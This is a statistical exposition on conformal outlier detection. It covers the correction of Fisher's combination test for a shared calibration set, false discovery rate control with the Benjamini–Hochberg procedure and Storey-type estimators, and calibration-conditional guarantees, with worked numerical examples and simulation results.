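An analyst sometimes wants to know whether a batch contains any outliers at all, for example if each one is too subtle to stand out by itself. The null hypothesis is then that all m inputs are inliers. A standard method is Fisher's combination test, which dates from 1925. It adds up the logarithms of the p-values,

T = −2 (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₘ),

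so that small p-values make T large. For independent, uniform p-values, T has a chi-square distribution with 2m degrees of freedom, whose mean is 2m and whose variance is 4m. The test rejects the null hypothesis at level α if T is at least χ²(2m; 1 − α), the value that this distribution exceeds with probability α.

Suppose a batch has ten inputs and every p-value is 0.2. None of them is remarkable alone, but T is 32.2 and the 5% threshold for 20 degrees of freedom is 31.4, so the test rejects. The test is meant to be sensitive to many small departures, but this also makes it vulnerable to a calibration set with low scores, which shifts all the p-values slightly downward.

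Bates and colleagues calculated the resulting error for large batches whose size is a fixed multiple of the calibration set, m = γn. The mean of T stays close to 2m, but its variance is 1 + γ times as large as the test assumes. A threshold meant to lie 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, as it does for a 5% test, really lies only 1.645/√(1 + γ) above it. As n grows, the probability of a false alarm therefore approaches

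P(Z > z / √(1 + γ)),

where Z is a standard normal variable and z is its upper α point, 1.645 for α = 5%. For γ = 3 the threshold is only 0.82 standard deviations above the mean, and the true error is 20.5%.

That figure is an average over calibration sets, whose errors vary widely. For a particular calibration set, the error approaches P(Z > z + √γ · W), where W is another standard normal variable that takes one value for each calibration set. When W is 0, its average value, the error is exactly 5%. For γ = 3, the tenth of calibration sets with the lowest W have an error of at least 71.7%, while the tenth with the highest W have an error below 0.01%. The following values come from the two formulas, for a nominal level of 5%.

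| Test inputs per calibration example (γ) | Average error | Error for the unluckiest tenth of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.8% | at least 10.8% |
| 1 | 12.2% | at least 35.8% |
| 3 | 20.5% | at least 71.7% |
| 10 | 31.0% | at least 99.2% |

The average error approaches 50% as γ grows further. Replacing the logarithm with another function of the p-values doesn't help, because Bates and colleagues prove the same limits for a broad class of tests that sum such a function.

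### The corrected test

Since the standard deviation of T is too large by a factor of √(1 + γ), it may seem enough to divide T by that factor. But this also shrinks the mean, which was correct, and the test almost never rejects. The correction of Bates and colleagues shrinks only the distance between T and its mean. Their test, slightly rearranged, rejects if

2m + (T − 2m)/√(1 + γ) ≥ χ²(2m; 1 − α).

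With 100 calibration examples and 300 test inputs, γ = 3 and the 5% threshold is about 658. If T is 680, the original test rejects. The correction halves only the excess over the mean of 600, which gives 600 + 80/2 = 640, below the threshold. Halving T itself would give 340, far below the mean.

Bates and colleagues checked the correction by simulation with 100,000 calibration scores and values of γ from 1/8 to 8. They also showed that for large samples the correction agrees with Brown's 1975 general adjustment for dependent p-values. For small samples, an analyst can get a threshold directly from the urn by simulating many batches of inliers, calculating T for each and taking the 95th percentile. *Powerful batch conformal prediction for classification* (2024) shows that p-values can still be simulated from uniform random numbers when each input is ranked only against calibration examples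 of one class.

The correction brings the average error back to 5%, but the error is still higher for some calibration sets. With γ = 3, it is at least 14.2% for the worst tenth. Bates and colleagues give a larger divisor for users who want to guard against this. In the limit of large samples, replacing the factor of 2 in the example with 2.35 keeps the error at or below 5% for 90% of calibration sets.

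*Conformal novelty detection for replicate point patterns with FDR or FWER control* (2025) later applied the corrected Fisher test to data in which each input is a whole pattern of points. The test had the highest power in every test case when the question was whether any pattern in a batch was unusual. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* extends the approach to the less strict question of whether the share of outliers in a batch exceeds a tolerated level. The corrected Fisher test covers the special case in which that level is zero.

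### Batches of ten in practice

In many applications, batches are much smaller than the calibration set. Bates and colleagues simulated this with a calibration set of 1,000 examples and 1,000 test inputs, each with 50 features, divided into 100 batches of ten. Ninety batches contained only inliers, and half of the inputs in the other ten were outliers. The researchers applied the original Fisher test to each batch, then used a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets one cut-off for many p-values, to limit the false discovery rate (here, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged batches).

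The test found nearly all the batches with outliers, but for many of the 100 simulated calibration sets the false discovery rate was noticeably above its target. All 100 batches share one calibration set, so an unlucky set affects every test in the same direction. This matters more than the dependence within a batch, which can't explain much of the excess because it raises the variance of T by less than 1% when m = 10 and n = 1,000. In a separate simulation without outliers, the tests' error rate exceeded the nominal 10%, especially when the batches were large.

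Bates and colleagues repeated the experiment on seven public data sets, following the same design as closely as they could. They scored inputs with an isolation forest, which treats an input as unusual if a few random splits of the data separate it from the rest. The calibration sets had about 1,100 to 2,000 examples, and the target false discovery rate was 10%.

| Data set | Batches with outliers detected | Average false discovery rate | 90th percentile over calibration sets |
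|---|---|---|---|
| ALOI (images of objects) | 0.1% | 7.0% | 20.0% |
| Cover (forest types) | 18.4% | 8.0% | 15.8% |
| Credit card fraud | 98.1% | 8.6% | 12.6% |
| KDDCup99 (network intrusions) | 100% | 9.1% | 14.5% |
| Mammography | 59.9% | 6.9% | 11.6% |
| Digits (pen strokes) | 96.8% | 8.4% | 14.1% |
| Shuttle (sensor readings) | 100% | 9.4% | 14.2% |

At this batch size, the uncorrected test's average false alarm rate met the target on every data set. But the 90th percentile was above 10% every time, so at least one team in ten would have had more false alarms than planned. With p-values adjusted to control false alarms for 90% of calibration sets, the 90th percentile fell below 10% on every data set except Cover, where it was 12%. The adjustment also reduced power, with the share of batches detected falling from 59.9% to 33.4% on Mammography and from 96.8% to 81.4% on Digits.

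Testing inputs in batches can reveal outliers that are hard to detect one by one. When Bates and colleagues tested the Digits inputs individually, they found 41.7% of the outliers, even with a looser false discovery target of 20%. The comparison somewhat favors batch testing, since flagging a batch doesn't identify which of its ten inputs are responsible.

### Tests that tolerate the dependence

Some tests that combine p-values need no correction for this dependence. The Simes test rejects if, for any k, the k-th smallest of the m p-values is at most kα/m. It remains valid because conformal p-values have a strong form of positive dependence called PRDS. Bates and colleagues also list the harmonic mean of the p-values as robust to positive dependence. Stouffer's test, which converts each p-value to a normal score and adds the scores, must be adjusted for the correlation. Even for the robust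 tests, the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, so an unlucky set can raise the error.

The robust tests are sensitive to different evidence from Fisher's test. With ten p-values of 0.2, Fisher's test rejects at the 5% level, while Simes is far from rejecting. If one p-value is 0.001 and the other nine are 0.5, Simes rejects because 0.001 is below 0.05/10, but Fisher's test misses the outlier because T is only 26.3. In the simulated batches, where half the inputs in an affected batch were outliers, Simes and the harmonic mean detected nothing. Simes is still the better choice for an analyst who expects one extreme input per batch, provided the calibration set is large enough to produce a very small p-value.

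*Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* adds the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, a classical comparison of two samples by ranks. Applied to calibration and test scores, it amounts to rejecting when the average conformal p-value is too low. It needs no correction because its null distribution treats the calibration scores as a random sample. The textbook variance of its statistic, mn(m + n + 1)/12, equals the variance implied by the correlation of 1/(n + 2). The test suits weak signals spread over many inputs. It is the most powerful rank test for a small share of outliers if each outlier scores like the higher of two randomly chosen inliers. Such an outlier outscores a random inlier only two times in three.

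The paper also argues against combination methods that remain valid under any dependence. Simes is at least as powerful as all of them and is valid for conformal p-values, so their broader guarantee has no benefit here. Choosing among Simes, Fisher and Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney is harder because the best one depends on outliers that nobody has seen yet. Trying all three and reporting the most significant result raises the false alarm rate, so the paper's method sets aside additional inliers and uses them to choose the test before the final comparison.

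## Controlling the false discovery rate over many inputs (from 2021)

Suppose a team checks 10,000 inputs, 10 of which are out of distribution, and flags every input with a p-value of at most 0.01. Each of the 9,990 inliers has a 1% chance of being flagged, so about 100 of them will be. Every p-value is valid, but even if the detector flags all 10 outliers, about 10 of every 11 flags will be false.

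A stricter level would shorten the list, but the right level depends on how many outliers the batch contains and how high they score, and the team knows neither. It is easier to say what share of false flags the reviewers can tolerate. The false discovery proportion (FDP) of a batch is

FDP = (number of inliers flagged) / (number of inputs flagged),

or zero if the system flags nothing. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of this proportion over random calibration sets and batches. In the example it is about 91% at best.

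### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard method for limiting the FDR in 1995. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) takes m p-values and a target level α and works in four steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and call them p₍₁₎, …, p₍ₘ₎.
2. Compare each p₍ₖ₎ with its own limit, αk/m.
3. Find the largest k for which p₍ₖ₎ ≤ αk/m.
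4. Flag the k inputs with the smallest p-values. If no k passes, flag nothing.

The limits come from a rough estimate of the FDP. At most about m·t inliers should have p-values at or below a cut-off t. If R inputs in total have p-values that low, the share of false flags should be at most about m·t/R. BH uses the largest t for which this estimate is at most α.

For example, a batch might have ten inputs, with 199 calibration examples and α = 0.1. Every p-value is then a multiple of 1/200, and the six smallest are as follows.

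| Rank k | p-value | Limit αk/m | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.03 | yes |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.04 | yes |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.05 | no |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.06 | no |

The other four, 0.41, 0.58, 0.77 and 0.93, are also above their limits, so BH flags four inputs. A fixed cut-off of 0.1 would flag five, but the estimated share of false flags would be 10 × 0.08/5, or 16%. The Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with α/m = 0.01 and flags only two. It is stricter because it limits the probability of any false flag in the batch.

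Only the largest passing rank determines which inputs BH flags. If the third p-value were 0.035, above its limit of 0.03, BH would still flag that input because the fourth p-value passes.

In the batch of 10,000, the p-value limit for ten flags at α = 0.1 is 0.0001. Only about one inlier would have a p-value that low, so if the detector ranked all ten outliers at the top, most of the flagged inputs would be outliers. This requires at least 9,999 calibration examples, because a smaller set can't produce a p-value of 0.0001.

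### Why a shared calibration set was a concern

The 1995 proof that BH controls the FDR assumed independent p-values, but sharing a calibration set makes them dependent. When an unlucky calibration set gives many inliers small p-values together, more p-values fall within their BH limits. This loosens the cut-off, so BH flags still more inliers. The same dependence invalidates Fisher's test, so BH could not be assumed to control the FDR.

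Two safe ways around the problem already existed, but both reduce power. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which works under any form of dependence, runs BH at the level α/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m). For ten inputs the divisor is 2.93, and in the example the corrected procedure flags two inputs instead of four. For 10,000 inputs the divisor is 9.8. The other way is to give each input its own part of the calibration set. With 199 examples and ten inputs, no p-value could then be below 0.05. The BH limit reaches 0.05 only at rank five, so the procedure would flag either at least five inputs or none. Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, consider both and reject them for their loss of power.

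Neither was necessary. Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli had proved in 2001 that BH also works for p-values with a certain kind of positive dependence, and Bates and colleagues proved that conformal p-values have this dependence.

### Positive regression dependence

The property is called positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS), and the subset here is the inliers. Its definition uses increasing sets. A set D of possible p-value vectors is increasing if raising some of the p-values of a vector in D never takes the vector out of D. "At least seven of the ten p-values exceed 0.05" describes an increasing set. So does "BH flags at most three inputs", because larger p-values can only lead to fewer flags. The p-values are PRDS on the inliers if, for every inlier i and every increasing set D,

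P((p₁, …, pₘ) ∈ D | pᵢ = x) never decreases as x increases.

In words, learning that one inlier has a larger p-value never makes it less likely that the p-values as a whole are large.

This condition is demanding, and Bates and colleagues remark that it is a well-known theoretical assumption but usually difficult to verify in applications. Their proof for conformal p-values combines two facts about the calibration scores.

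The first follows from the formula for the p-value, which counts the calibration scores at or above the test score. If the calibration scores go up, this count stays the same or rises, and so does every p-value in the batch.

The second is that a large p-value for one inlier is evidence of high calibration scores. If the inlier's score is pooled with the n calibration scores and all n + 1 are sorted from highest to lowest, a p-value of k/(n + 1) means that the inlier is in place k and the calibration scores are the other n. For example, if the pooled scores are 9, 7, 4 and 2 and the inlier has the 9, its p-value is 1/4 and the calibration scores are 7, 4 and 2. If it has the 2, its p-value is 1 and the calibration scores are 9, 7 and 4, each higher than its counterpart in the first case. Exchangeability makes the inlier's place independent of the pooled values, so knowing k doesn't change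 their distribution, only which one is removed.

So a larger p-value for one inlier implies higher calibration scores, which imply larger p-values for all the other inputs. *The Randomized BH Procedure* (2026) gives a shorter argument, which fixes the pooled scores and the scores of all other test inputs so that k alone determines the other p-values. If another input scores 5 in the example, its p-value is 2/4 when the inlier's score is 9 and 3/4 when the inlier's score is 4 or 2. No p-value can fall as k rises, and averaging over the fixed scores gives PRDS.

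### From PRDS to a bound on the false discovery rate

Let R be the number of inputs that BH flags. It flags inlier i exactly when pᵢ ≤ αR/m, and that flag adds 1/R to the FDP. The inlier's expected contribution to the FDP is therefore

Σᵣ (1/r) · P(pᵢ ≤ αr/m and R = r),

where r runs from 1 to m. The p-value is valid, so P(pᵢ ≤ αr/m) is at most αr/m. The factor r cancels, and the contribution is at most

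(α/m) · Σᵣ P(R = r | pᵢ ≤ αr/m).

If the condition after the bar were the same in every term, the probabilities would add up to at most 1. But it becomes looser as r grows, and this is where the proof uses PRDS. Each term equals

P(R ≥ r | pᵢ ≤ αr/m) − P(R ≥ r + 1 | pᵢ ≤ αr/m).

We can loosen the condition in the second probability to pᵢ ≤ α(r + 1)/m. Under PRDS, allowing a larger pᵢ cannot make a high number of flags more likely, so the second probability doesn't increase and the difference doesn't decrease. The second probability in each term now cancels the first probability in the next, leaving only P(R ≥ 1 | pᵢ ≤ α/m), which is at most 1.

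Each inlier therefore contributes at most α/m. If π₀ is the share of inliers in the batch, there are π₀m of them, and

FDR ≤ π₀α ≤ α.

If seven of the ten inputs in the example are inliers, the FDR is at most 7%. The bound holds even though false flags tend to cluster. An unlucky calibration set can produce dozens of false flags in one batch, but that batch's FDP can't exceed 1. Fisher's test lacks this protection because an unlucky calibration set shifts the whole sum the test uses.

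In a batch without outliers, every flag is false, so the FDP is 1 if BH flags anything and 0 if it doesn't. The FDR is therefore the probability of flagging anything, which the bound keeps at or below α. BH flags something exactly when the Simes test rejects, so the bound also proves that the Simes test is valid. *Conformal novelty detection for replicate point patterns with FDR or FWER control* uses this result to justify the Hochberg procedure for teams that can't tolerate a single false flag. The procedure finds the largest k with p₍ₖ₎ ≤ α/(m − k + 1) and flags the k smallest p-values. It flags at least as many inputs as Bonferroni with the same guarantee, although in the example it also stops at two. Earlier proofs for the Hochberg procedure required a stronger kind of positive dependence, and the paper gives a counterexample showing that conformal p-values lack it.

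Bates and colleagues tested individual inputs from their seven public data sets, with a target FDR of 20% and a correction for π₀ (explained in the section on Storey's estimate below). Each batch had about 750 to 2,000 inputs, a tenth of them outliers.

| Data set | Average FDR | Outliers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ALOI | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Cover | 9.9% | 1.2% |
| Credit card fraud | 19.1% | 67.9% |
| KDDCup99 | 19.4% | 75.4% |
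| Mammography | 18.7% | 17.6% |
| Digits | 20.2% | 41.7% |
| Shuttle | 19.6% | 98.1% |

The average FDR is close to or below the target in every case, and the small excess for Digits is probably simulation noise. The share of outliers found ranges from almost none to nearly all, depending on the detector and the data.

### Counting calibration scores

Mary and Roquain reached the same bound independently in 2021, without using PRDS. Their proof follows from an equivalent way to run BH that never computes a p-value. Sort all the calibration and test scores together and raise a threshold from the bottom. At each point, let V be the number of calibration scores at or above the threshold and K the number of test scores there. Stop as soon as

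(V + 1)/(n + 1) · m/K ≤ α,

and flag the K remaining test inputs. If no test scores remain, flag nothing. The left-hand side is the estimated FDP again, with the calibration scores showing how many inliers to expect above the threshold. In the worked example, the estimate is still 16% when the threshold reaches the fifth-highest test score, where V = 15 and K = 5. It falls to 10% once V = 7 and K = 4, and the procedure flags the same four inputs as before. Sorting is the slowest step, so the method is practical for millions of scores.

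To bound the FDR, let V₀ be the number of inliers in the batch that score at or above the threshold, and consider how the ratio V₀/(V + 1) changes as the threshold rises. Suppose three inliers and four calibration scores remain, so the ratio is 3/5. By exchangeability, each of these seven is equally likely to be the next to fall below the threshold. With probability 3/7 it is an inlier and the ratio falls to 2/5. With probability 4/7 it is a calibration score and the ratio rises to 3/4. The expected ratio is therefore still 3/5. The same calculation works for any counts until the calibration scores run out, after which the ratio can only fall. This makes the ratio a supermartingale, so no stopping rule can raise its expected value above its starting value of π₀m/(n + 1).

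When the procedure stops, the FDP is V₀/K, which equals V₀/(V + 1) times (V + 1)/K. The stopping rule keeps the second factor at or below α(n + 1)/m. Multiplying this bound by π₀m/(n + 1) gives π₀α.

This route also gives a lower bound. Mary and Roquain prove that

π₀m/(n + 1) · ⌊α(n + 1)/m⌋ ≤ FDR ≤ π₀α,

where ⌊x⌋ is the largest whole number that does not exceed x. If α(n + 1)/m is a whole number, the two sides are equal and the FDR is exactly π₀α. In the worked example it is 0.1 × 200/10 = 2, so with seven inliers the FDR is exactly 7%. With 149 calibration examples it would be 1.5, and the FDR would lie between 4.7% and 7%. The equality arises because every BH limit is then a value that a conformal p-value can take, so none of the allowed error goes unused. A team that can generate as many calibration examples as it likes, for instance from a simulator, can choose n to make it hold.

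The exact result doesn't depend on the detector, so a low FDR is no evidence that the detector works. A detector that returned random numbers would also have an FDR of π₀α, because it would flag something in only a fraction α of batches, and on average a share π₀ of those flags would be inliers.

Astronomers were already using a version of the procedure to search for faint galaxies in the early universe, which gave Mary and Roquain a practical reason to study it. The candidates were local peaks in a set of images taken at many wavelengths. The calibration set consisted of local minima from the same images, with their signs reversed, on the reasoning that noise alone should produce dips as often as peaks. The calibration and test sets each had about 3.3 million scores.

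The procedure had appeared still earlier, in work on choosing variables for a regression. Weinstein, Barber and Candès (2017), in *A Power and Prediction Analysis for Knockoffs with Lasso Statistics*, added fake variables that could have no connection to the outcome, then fitted the lasso, a method that admits variables one by one as its penalty decreases. A variable's score is how early it enters, and the fake variables serve as the calibration set. If many fakes have entered by some point, many of the real variables that entered by then are probably irrelevant too. The paper's stopping rule is the counting rule above. Its theorem gives the bound π₀α for any scores that are exchangeable among the fake and irrelevant variables, and the proof uses nothing specific to regression.

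### Storey's estimate of the share of inliers

When many inputs are outliers, BH is stricter than it has to be. With α = 0.1 and a batch that is half inliers, the true FDR is at most 5%. If the team knew π₀, it could run BH at level α/π₀ = 0.2 and still stay within 10%. John Storey proposed an estimate of π₀ that uses the large p-values. The p-values of inliers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of outliers should mostly be small. Above some value λ, nearly all the p-values should therefore belong to inliers, and a share of about 1 − λ of all inliers should lie there. This gives

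π̂₀ = (1 + number of p-values at or above λ) / (m(1 − λ)),

and the team runs BH at level α/π̂₀. In the worked example with λ = 0.5, three p-values are at or above λ, so π̂₀ is 4/5 and the new level is 0.125. The limit for rank five rises from 0.05 to 0.0625, still below 0.08, and the number of flags stays at four.

PRDS alone doesn't guarantee FDR control for this version, because the estimated share of inliers can be too low exactly when many inliers have small p-values. For example, suppose 100 nearly identical video frames, all inliers, receive the same p-value. These p-values satisfy PRDS, and plain BH flags the frames with probability at most 10%. But whenever the shared p-value is below λ = 0.5, no p-value exceeds λ, and the estimate falls to 1/50 although the true share is 1. The level then rises from 0.1 to 5, and the system flags all 100 frames. This happens about half the time,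 so the FDR is about 50%.

The dependence among conformal p-values has the same direction, so it was a surprise when Bates and colleagues proved that Storey's correction keeps the FDR at or below α. They first showed that, for p-values with PRDS, the worst case is when some inlier has the smallest possible p-value, 1/(n + 1). The FDR is at most α if the average of 1/(1 + A) in that case is at most 1/(m₀(1 − λ)), where A is the number of p-values at or above λ and m₀ is the number of inliers.

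For conformal p-values, this average can be bounded. Another inlier's p-value reaches λ exactly when its score lies below a certain calibration score. Let Q be the probability of this given the calibration set. Given Q, each of the other m₀ − 1 inliers counts towards A independently, and a standard inequality for the binomial distribution bounds the average of 1/(1 + A) by 1/(m₀Q). An unlucky calibration set makes Q small and 1/Q large, but the average of 1/Q over calibration sets is exactly 1/(1 − λ), as the bound requires. With the identical frames, either all or none of the p-values reach λ, and no such averaging takes place.

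The calculation requires λ to be a multiple of 1/(n + 1) and must count p-values equal to λ. Bates and colleagues write "greater than λ" in their main text but "at least λ" in their proof. *On min-Storey estimators for multiple testing and conformal novelty detection* (Gao and Roquain, 2026) shows that the proof fails with "greater than λ". With one calibration example, ten inliers and λ = 1/2, that version gives about 1.37 for a quantity that must not exceed 1. The difference is small with a large calibration set, but counting the ties has no drawback.

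### Choosing λ from the data

If λ is small, the count includes outliers and the estimate is too high, while if λ is close to 1, few p-values are left to count and the estimate is noisy. Gao and Roquain report that no single λ is best in every setting and that 1/2 is a common default. Trying several values and keeping the lowest estimate would favour estimates that are low by chance.

The min-Storey estimator keeps the lowest estimate but multiplies it by a correction factor of at least 1 to compensate for the search. The factor depends on n, m and two settings of the method, so a team can compute it in advance by simulating inliers. It approaches 1 as the calibration set and the batch grow. The resulting estimate never decreases when a p-value increases, so the proof of FDR control holds for conformal p-values at any sample size.

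A second estimator, interval-min-Storey, deals with outliers that have large p-values. A detector may score some outliers as more ordinary than most inliers, and Storey's method counts these as inliers. Interval-min-Storey instead estimates π₀ from the interval with the fewest p-values relative to its length. This estimate can fall when a p-value rises, so the proof requires a cap on the BH cut-off, which the method chooses from the data.

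Gao and Roquain compared the estimators in a simulation with 1,000 calibration examples and 1,000 test inputs, half of them outliers. Some outliers scored only slightly higher than inliers, and others scored very low.

| Method | Average estimate of π₀ (true value 0.5) | Average number of flags |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BH | none (uses 1) | 99.7 |
| Storey, λ = 0.5 | 0.82 | 106.8 |
| Min-Storey | 0.79 | 107.6 |
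| Interval-min-Storey | 0.71 | 112.6 |

All four methods guarantee the same FDR, so the extra flags are a real but modest gain. Setting λ = 0.5 already gave most of the benefit of min-Storey. Even the best estimate is far above 0.5, because no method that uses only p-values can detect outliers whose p-values look like those of inliers. The interval version approaches the best achievable estimate slowly as samples grow. Its proven error bound shrinks roughly with the eighth root of the smaller of n and m, so halving the bound requires more than 256 times as much data. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the two new methods tended to find the most outliers, with the interval version slightly behind because its correction factor is larger.

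### What the proofs assume

The PRDS proof assumes that the inliers in the batch are independent of one another, of the calibration set and of the outliers. The outliers may depend on each other in any way. Mary and Roquain assume only that the inliers and the calibration examples are jointly exchangeable and independent of the outliers. The video frames violate both sets of assumptions because they resemble each other far more than they resemble the calibration examples. Plain BH still controls the false discovery rate in that extreme case, but neither theorem guarantees this.

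Overlapping inputs raise the same difficulty in physics. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) simulates a search through 200 candidate regions, ten of which contain a signal, with one calibration set of background events. BH at level 0.1 sets its cut-off just past the ten true signals. The paper instead uses the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction for overlapping search windows, where nobody has established PRDS. With 200 regions, this correction reduces the level from 0.1 to 0.017. The paper also recommends it for p-values that weight the calibration examples to match a shifted population, a case that *Almost Controlled* (2026) studies for uncorrected BH.

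The proofs also assume continuous scores, so that ties have probability zero. For detectors that produce ties, Bates and colleagues show that PRDS still holds if the p-values break ties at random, separately for each test input. *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* (2026) proves a similar result, but instead of independence it assumes that the calibration and inlier scores are exchangeable given the outlier scores.

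Bates and colleagues also fix the score before seeing the calibration or test data, but the guarantee doesn't require this. Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022) prove in *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* that PRDS and the FDR bound hold for a score learned from the calibration and test inputs together, as long as reordering those inputs leaves the score unchanged. The original conformal anomaly detector doesn't meet this condition, because it computes a new set of comparison scores for each test input. Each of its p-values is valid on its own, but Marandon and colleagues point out that such full conformal p-values generally lack PRDS, so the argument for BH doesn't apply.

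The team has to decide which inputs belong to the batch before it sees their p-values. Suppose an analyst in the worked example discards the five inputs with the largest p-values because they are obviously normal. BH then runs with m = 5, the limit for rank five doubles to 0.1, and the input with p = 0.08 is flagged. Its score hasn't changed, but the batch no longer includes the evidence of how common such p-values are among inliers. Stopping a data stream as soon as BH flags something causes a similar problem, because the p-values then determine the size of the batch.

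## Guarantees for the calibration set in hand (from 2012)

A hospital that installs a conformal alarm usually collects one set of normal scans and ranks every later scan against it. The guarantees for single flags and for batches hold on average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. This is useful to a vendor with a hundred installations, each with its own calibration set, because lucky and unlucky sets balance out. It is less useful to a single hospital, which keeps the same lucky or unlucky set for as long as it uses the alarm. Bates and colleagues raise the same worry about a company that buys one expensive set of clean examples and builds its detector on it.

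### How far the false positive rate can stray

In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) worked out how much the false positive rate varies from one calibration set to another. The paper deals mainly with prediction sets, which contain every label that a classifier cannot rule out, but one of its examples is a spam filter that works the same way as a conformal alarm. The calibration set contains only legitimate email, and the filter rejects a message if its p-value is at most the chosen level.

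Suppose the user flags an input when p ≤ α, and let ℓ be the integer part of (n + 1)α. The rule then flags every input that scores above the ℓ-th highest calibration score. The false positive rate for this calibration set is the probability that a new inlier scores above that score.

For each calibration score, consider the probability that a fresh inlier scores higher. If the scores are independent and have a continuous distribution, these n probabilities behave like n independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The highest calibration score has the smallest of them, and the ℓ-th highest score has the ℓ-th smallest. The false positive rate is therefore the ℓ-th smallest of n uniform random numbers, which has a known distribution:

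false positive rate ~ Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ).

Its mean is ℓ/(n + 1), in agreement with the average guarantee, and its standard deviation is

√( ℓ(n + 1 − ℓ) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2)) ).

The same result follows from counting. The false positive rate exceeds E exactly when fewer than ℓ of the n calibration scores fall in the top fraction E of inlier scores. With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.05, ℓ is 5. The false positive rate is therefore above 8% when at most four of the 99 scores land in the top 8%, which happens for about 9.5% of calibration sets.

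The table gives the values for three sizes of calibration set. The last column shows the rate that 10% of calibration sets exceed.

| Calibration examples n | Cut-off α | Mean rate | Standard deviation (percentage points) | One set in ten exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.90% | 2.96 | 13.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.99% | 0.95 | 11.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10.00% | 0.30 | 10.4% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99% | 0.98 | 2.3% |
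| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.00% | 0.31 | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.00% | 0.10 | 1.1% |

The standard deviation of the false positive rate across calibration sets is roughly 1/√(nα) times its mean. This ratio depends on the number of calibration scores beyond the cut-off, about nα, so a set that is large enough at α = 0.1 may be too small at α = 0.01. With 100 examples and α = 0.01, a single score determines the cut-off, and 13% of calibration sets give a false positive rate above 2%, twice the intended rate. Even with 1,600 examples, the rate exceeds 1.5% for about 3% of sets.

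Statisticians had known the underlying result since the 1940s from work on tolerance regions. A tolerance region is a range that contains, say, at least 80% of a population with probability 99%. Vovk showed that split conformal methods produce such regions for scores.

The Beta law requires independent calibration examples, a stronger condition than the exchangeability needed for the average guarantee. It also assumes no tied scores. Angelopoulos and colleagues show for prediction sets that the Beta distribution becomes a bound when scores tie, so ties can only make a detector more conservative.

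### Checks on real data

Novello and colleagues tested the law on the Street View House Numbers collection by splitting its extra set of about 530,000 images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000. For each calibration set, they measured the false positive rate at a cut-off of 0.1 on the other 520,000 or so images. The Beta distribution that best fitted the 53 rates had parameters very close to the predicted ones. The predicted standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points, so about two thirds of such sets should have rates between 9.7% and 10.3%.

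An earlier check by Vovk split 4,601 email messages into 2,602 for training, 999 for calibration and 1,000 for testing. A message counted as an error if the p-value for its true label was at most 5%, which corresponds to a false flag. Over eight random splits, the error rate ranged from 4.1% to 7.7% and averaged 5.75%.

The highest value, 7.7%, is somewhat surprising because it is almost three standard deviations above 5%. The Beta law gives a standard deviation of 0.69 percentage points, and measuring the rate on only 1,000 messages adds about the same amount of variance, which brings the combined standard deviation to nearly one point. Vovk reports that other random splits usually gave fewer errors and concludes that the results do not grossly violate the theory. The eight splits reuse the same messages, so they are weaker evidence than eight separate data sets would be.

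### A stricter cut-off for a fixed rule

A team that uses one fixed cut-off can guard against an unlucky calibration set by lowering the cut-off. Suppose the team has 1,000 calibration examples and wants a false positive rate of at most 5%. If it flags inputs with p ≤ 0.05, the rate will exceed 5% for 48% of possible calibration sets.

To be 90% sure that its false positive rate stays within 5%, the team needs the largest ℓ for which a Beta(ℓ, 1,001 − ℓ) variable exceeds 0.05 with probability at most 10%. This is ℓ = 41, so the team would flag inputs with p ≤ 41/1001, or about 0.041. The false positive rate would then average 4.1%, so for a single fixed rule, protecting against an unlucky calibration set lowers the average rate by less than one percentage point.

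Vovk also gives a simpler but cruder version. With probability at least 1 − δ, the false positive rate at level α is at most

α + √( log(1/δ) / (2n) ),

where log is the natural logarithm. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1 the margin is 0.034, so a team relying on this formula would have to lower its cut-off from 0.05 to 0.016. The formula is convenient for proofs, but a team with a computer has no reason to prefer it to the exact calculation.

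### Validity at every cut-off at once

The Beta law describes one cut-off chosen in advance. BH chooses its cut-off after seeing the p-values, so a bound for a single level isn't enough. Bates and colleagues therefore define a stronger property, calibration-conditional validity. An adjusted p-value p̃ has this property if, for an inlier,

P[ P(p̃ ≤ t | calibration set) ≤ t for every t between 0 and 1 ] ≥ 1 − δ.

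The inner probability is over a new inlier, with the calibration set held fixed, and the outer probability is over the draw of that set. With δ = 0.1, at least nine in ten teams have p-values that are valid for their own calibration set at all levels simultaneously. The other teams have no such assurance, and a team cannot tell from its calibration scores alone which group it is in.

The repair uses the uniform random numbers behind the Beta law. Let U₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ U₍ₙ₎ be n such numbers in ascending order. For a given calibration set, flagging every input with p ≤ r/(n + 1) has a false positive rate of U₍ᵣ₎. The method needs a list of limits b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ that satisfies

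P( U₍ᵣ₎ ≤ bᵣ for every r from 1 to n ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The adjustment replaces each p-value r/(n + 1) with bᵣ and leaves a p-value of 1 unchanged. Suppose a user flags inputs with adjusted p-values of at most t, and let r be the largest rank with bᵣ ≤ t. The false positive rate is U₍ᵣ₎. If all the limits hold, U₍ᵣ₎ ≤ bᵣ ≤ t for every choice of t, so the user may choose t after looking at the data.

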